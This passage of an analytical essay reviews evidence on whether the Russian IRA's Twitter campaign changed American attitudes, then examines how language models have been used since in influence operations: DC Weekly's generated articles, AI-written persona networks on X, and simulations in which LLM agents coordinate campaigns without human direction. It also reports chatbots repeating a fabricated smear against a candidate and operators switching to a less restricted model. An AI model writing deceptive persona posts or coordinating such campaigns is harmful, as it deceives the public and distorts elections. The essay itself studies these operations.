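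- feelings about the other party
- willingness to have its members as relatives, friends or colleagues
- self-described ideology
- opinions on political issues
- the number of political accounts a person followed
- the share of those accounts that belonged to the person's own side

A study of American Twitter users in late 2017 found that interacting with Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts had no significant effect on any of the political attitudes and behaviors it measured. But only 44 people in the main comparison had interacted with the IRA, against 1,106 who had not, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. Twitter had also suspended many of the accounts by then. A longer comparison, from February 2016 to April 2018, included 213 people who had interacted with the IRA and also found no significant effect, though it measured only where people placed themselves on a five-point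 ideology scale. The study could not determine whether the IRA had affected the 2016 election.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used data from the election itself. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion tweets from the accounts these people followed and searched them for IRA posts, including those shared by ordinary users. They could tell which posts might have appeared in a person's feed, but not which ones the person had read.

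About 15 people, 1% of the respondents, accounted for 70% of the exposure to IRA posts, and 10% of respondents accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Only 1% of the IRA's accounts were responsible for 89% of the exposure, which is another reason to doubt that one account could easily replace another.

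Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the IRA's posts and changes in people's opinions, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated the effect of the posts on support for Trump at −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The top of that range is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, so the estimate alone does not rule out an effect that could matter in a very close state. Such an effect is unlikely, however, because the posts mostly reached people who already supported Trump.

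Almond and colleagues, however, found signs of an effect on PredictIt, a market where Americans bet on elections. They studied 15 Russian holidays before the 2016 vote, when the IRA tweeted less. On those days, the implied chance of a Republican victory fell by about one percentage point and the Democrats' chance rose by about the same. The test is ingenious because Russian holidays have no other obvious reason to affect American betting. But 15 holidays is a small sample, and the same approach found no effect on stock prices or on the general mood of English-language tweets. Voters are also unlikely to change their minds for a day and then change back, so the effect, if real, may have been on the people placing bets.

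The survey results weigh heavily against the idea that the IRA's tweets directly persuaded many Americans, but they don't cover the rest of the Russian effort. In *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (Hendrix, 2023), Joshua Tucker, one of Eady's co-authors, stressed that the study could not measure the effects of Facebook posts, hacked emails or news stories that quoted IRA tweets. He said some people had wrongly taken it as evidence that Russia had not tried to interfere.

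### Did amplification work?

Warren's hypothesis is about the people the IRA retweeted, and the surveys included hardly any of them. Eady and colleagues estimate that the United States had about 51 million adult Twitter users in 2016. Even if all of the roughly 100,000 amplified accounts had belonged to Americans, a random sample of 1,496 users would include about three of them.

The surveys would also have missed much of the effect on everyone else. When a user retweets a message that the IRA has retweeted, Twitter credits the original author, so the researchers would not have counted it as exposure to the IRA. If amplification had made political discussion on Twitter more extreme generally, it would have affected respondents with and without IRA posts in their feeds, so comparing the two groups might have shown no effect.

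Dutta and colleagues came closer to testing the hypothesis. They identified 837,688 outside users whom the IRA had mentioned, replied to or retweeted, and focused on those it had contacted in all three ways. After they removed likely bots and people who tweeted mainly in other languages, 4,895 users remained. They compared each person's activity in the six months before and after the first contact. The number of tweets rose by between 10% and 26%, depending on the group, and mentions of Trump's account rose by between 28% and 146%. The increase in tweeting was larger among people who had replied to or mentioned an IRA account.

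These are the changes that Warren's theory predicts, but other causes could easily have produced them. The IRA first contacted most of these users in 2014 and 2015, so for many of them the later months fell closer to the election, when people were talking about Trump more anyway. The IRA may also have noticed people because they were becoming more active. Users who never responded to it increased their tweeting too, by 10% to 15%. Dutta and colleagues collected 8,023 random users for comparison, but these users had no date of first contact, so the study could show only that the two groups behaved differently, not that one had changed more than the other. The researchers did not claim that the IRA had caused the increases.

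Warren had outlined a better test in 2018. He would take the thousand or so accounts that the IRA retweeted and mentioned most, pair each with a similar account it had ignored, and see whether the first group became more active. He would also check whether the IRA had picked people whose views would make their side look more extreme. He warned that the campaign might have indirectly influenced some accounts in the control group.

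## What language models have changed since

The IRA needed people for most of what it did on Twitter: writing slogans and jokes in colloquial English, choosing subjects, staying in character and winning followers. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and write to instructions, can now do some of this work. The evidence is strongest for writing and much weaker for maintaining personas.

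### Writing: the case of DC Weekly

The most careful measurements come from a real campaign involving DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Its ordinary articles provided cover for more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media posts, some by members of the US Congress, repeated one claim, that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

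In September 2023 the operators started using a language model to write the site's articles. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a PNAS Nexus study that Linvill and Warren co-wrote, compared the site before and after the change. The researchers had downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before the BBC exposed it that December, and they analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

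They dated the change to 20 September. Until then, DC Weekly copied every article word for word from one of a few other sites, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with its own. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures often matched an article that another outlet had published the same day. One article from that first day ended with a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 model had generated it.

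After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during an earlier, busier period. Wack and colleagues used that period for comparison because output had dropped sharply in the two months before adoption, and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. Their choice doesn't explain the drop, however. The operators may have been reorganising the whole site, perhaps with new staff or more money, and the researchers cannot rule out other changes at the same time.

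The model also may not have saved much labour, since copying and pasting is already quick. It probably helped more by giving the site more material to use. The site had previously copied outlets that already had the slant it wanted, mainly the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. With a model to add the slant, the site could also use Fox News and translate Russian state media.

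To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it, and asked how much readers agreed with each article's main claim. People who read an article from either period agreed with its claim more than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods.

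Writers at other outlets had written the older articles, so the experiment compared a model's rewriting with copied journalism, not with the operators' own writing. A model might have helped the IRA's staff more, because they had to write in English themselves. On the other hand, DC Weekly was a website whose fictional journalists needed little more than a byline, so it resembles the IRA's News Feeds much more than it resembles a network of personas who joke and argue.

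Other real campaigns have used models less skilfully. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a review of several operations by the research firm Graphika, found that AI had increased their speed and scale but that the content was often poor, with garbled text and stiff synthetic presenters.

### Choosing what to post

DC Weekly's operators also seem to have used the model to help select articles. Stray notes in the published articles show that it scored source articles for importance, giving 75, for example, to a Fox News article about alleged abuses at the US tax agency. Wack and colleagues presume that the scores influenced what the site published, but they could not tell whether a person made the final choice.

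They also measured whether the site's subjects became more varied. They used a statistical method that treats each article as a mixture of topics, 28 in this case, and calculated the entropy of each mixture:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. Entropy is zero when an article has only one topic and rises as the topics become more evenly mixed. Average entropy rose from 0.29 before the change to 0.45 after it, and it also rose with every other number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48.

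An average over articles measures how mixed each article is, although Wack and colleagues interpret the result as broader coverage. A site with 28 articles, each on a single different subject, would score zero. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site's coverage had broadened.

A second analysis used a language model to score each article from 0 to 1 on how strongly it matched a subject. The table compares June with October 2023.

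| Subject | June (before) | October (after) |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The rise in the site's coverage of guns and crime remained after Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Ukraine and Israel, which Hamas had attacked in October. The rise resembles the slight preference for shootings that Warren had noticed in the News Feeds' headlines. It may also have been an accident, because the site changed its sources and its method of writing at the same time.

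More recent campaigns have used models for planning and technical work. According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes operators who used ChatGPT for programming and data handling as well as for posts. The IRA had separate departments for such work.

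### Keeping up a persona

The closest counterpart to the IRA's troll accounts is a network on X (formerly Twitter) that Linvill and Warren found in 2024. It had at least 686 accounts, which posed as American conservatives and posted more than 130,000 times between January and September. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) concludes that a language model wrote the posts, all of which were replies to real users. Most of the political ones supported Donald Trump or attacked Democrats, while others discussed sport, probably as camouflage. The campaign was probably domestic.

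People still seem to have designed some of the profiles, matching banners to profile pictures. Some posts revealed that a language model had written them. One account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by introducing itself as an AI language model trained by OpenAI. The operators switched to a less restricted model in June 2024, but traces of its instructions also appeared in the posts.

These accounts never answered replies, so they didn't have to remember or defend what they had said. The network averaged about 500 posts a day, compared with about 2,000 for the IRA's English-language accounts in the working paper. Linvill and Warren thought it was probably much cheaper to run than a human troll farm, but they had no figures for its staff or costs.

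Similar networks have appeared since. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 accounts that posted reworded versions of the same messages in support of the second Trump administration. In *A New Brood* (2026), Murray, Linvill and Warren identified a network of AI-assisted accounts, very likely run from China, that posed as Australians, Americans and Filipinos. ASPI's *X’s pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* reports that Ella Murray called it "an AI-powered troll farm". The network resembled one of at least 5,000 accounts that the security company CyberCX (2024) had judged to be still in development.

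Anthropic disclosed nine influence operations in September 2026. According to WDBO, some groups had created hundreds of accounts that posed as ordinary people and used them to push one political view over a week. None of these campaigns shows a model sustaining a convincing character for months or years, as the IRA did with Jenn_Abrams.

Some operators still work much as the IRA did. In March 2026 Clemson researchers identified about 60 accounts linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which posed as Latina women in Texas and as Scottish and Irish people, among others. Linvill told PolitiFact that such campaigns create accounts "by hand" and work their way into particular communities. Euronews (2026) reported that the accounts spent months attracting followers, for instance with pictures of Scottish landscapes and support for independence, before they switched to pro-Iranian messages.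 The IRA's accounts made a similar move from fitting in to amplification. Operators who create accounts by hand may still use a language model to write the posts.

### Gaining an audience

AI-run accounts have struggled most to find an audience. By mid-September 2024 the 686 accounts had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one response for every 23 posts. They averaged 24 followers each, most of them apparently fake. A typical post still got several dozen views because the accounts replied to real users.

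The network Alethea described reached 4.7 million views in total, according to The Insider. Linvill told NBC News that accounts like these might "massage perceptions" through sheer numbers, but are not really there for engagement. He had told Axios in *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) that AI-powered posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year.

The size of a network is a poor guide to its reach. In August 2026 X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American data centres (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*). Linvill traced at least 59 of the accounts that had posted about data centres and found no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said (The Next Web, *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher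 checked*). X had probably suspended the accounts before they could attract followers.

A few accounts get far more responses than the rest. The contractor Two Six Technologies found that a typical inauthentic Russian or Chinese account received one response for every 3 to 50 posts. But each year about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 responses per post. Some of those responses came from other fake accounts. The IRA's audience was just as concentrated in a few accounts.

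The most successful recent campaign is a Russian operation known as Storm-1516, which since 2023 has invented stories and used social media influencers to spread them to their followers. Linvill and Warren described a new study of 11 of its stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. They counted how many posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy also contained a word specific to the story, such as "Cartier". In the week after a story appeared, an average of 8% of the posts about him mentioned it.

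That is a large share of a conversation about a head of state, but a keyword count can include people who mock or deny a story. The count measures what people talk about, which Linvill thinks is the operation's real target, but not what they believe. It also doesn't isolate any contribution from AI, since the influencers distributed the story.

Chatbots may offer influence campaigns a route to an audience that the IRA never had. In October 2026 a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated the claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Users may trust a chatbot's answer more than a stranger's post, but this case doesn't show how many voters saw or believed the claims.

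### Campaigns in simulation

Simulations can test whether models could also do the work of the IRA's managers, who had to coordinate its operators. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a small social network with 50 agents, language models that choose and carry out actions. Ten had instructions to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. No human chose the agents' actions or told them how to coordinate.

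The researchers tested three arrangements, three times each. When the campaign agents knew only their common goal, 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. This rose to 96% when they also knew who their teammates were, and was 94% when they regularly voted on strategy.

Re-shares of the campaign's posts by ordinary agents also rose, from 0.75 per post in the first arrangement to 1.02 in the second and 1.19 in the third. But ordinary agents didn't comment more, and the campaign's audience became no more diverse. The whole audience consisted of language models, and the campaign controlled a fifth of the accounts, a far larger share than a troll farm could expect on a real platform.

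In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, including the audience. A hidden manager program received reports on a campaign and gave new directions to its accounts. The researchers compared each run with a matching run without the campaign to measure how much further the simulated public moved towards the campaign's goal.

In this system, a language model assesses each message an agent sees, and a preset rule determines how far the agent's opinion moves. The movement therefore depends partly on the researchers' assumptions, and they state that it does not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulations suggest that models can take over much of the planning and coordination, but they provide no evidence that real people would follow or trust the accounts.

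### Is labour still the limit?

The IRA's output fell when its staff took a holiday, but software doesn't need holidays. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, called the new efficiency, speed and scale unprecedented. DC Weekly's growth supports his claim, as does CopyCop's. According to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, this Russian operation, which uses language models to rewrite news, set up more than 200 websites in 2025.

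The IRA was limited by reach as well as labour, since most of its accounts reached few people even with human writers. Models make it cheaper to produce more of the obscure, interchangeable accounts that best fit Linvill and Warren's "industrial" description. No one has yet shown that models can produce another account with the reach of @TEN_GOP. Storm-1516's use of influencers and Iran's patient work inside communities suggest that operators still have to find an audience by other means.

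The known cases may make AI-run accounts look less capable than they are. AM 920 The Answer's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* recounts that researchers found an early network of more than a thousand bots, which they named fox8, because its operators had failed to remove ChatGPT's refusals from the posts. More careful operators would be harder to catch. Outsiders also have less data to work with because platforms share data from their takedowns much less often than they used to, as DiResta points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. AI companies can partly fill the gap by spotting campaigns while operators are still preparing them, but they may not see who reads the posts.

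On the present evidence, influence operations are limited more by the difficulty of winning an audience and its trust than by the work of producing text and handling routine administration. Language models have made that work cheaper, and in 2024 Linvill expected operators to get "better at it" (Reader Supported News, *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*). If a network of model-run personas won a large, genuine following and kept it through months of conversation, that would be strong evidence that audience and trust were no longer the main limits.
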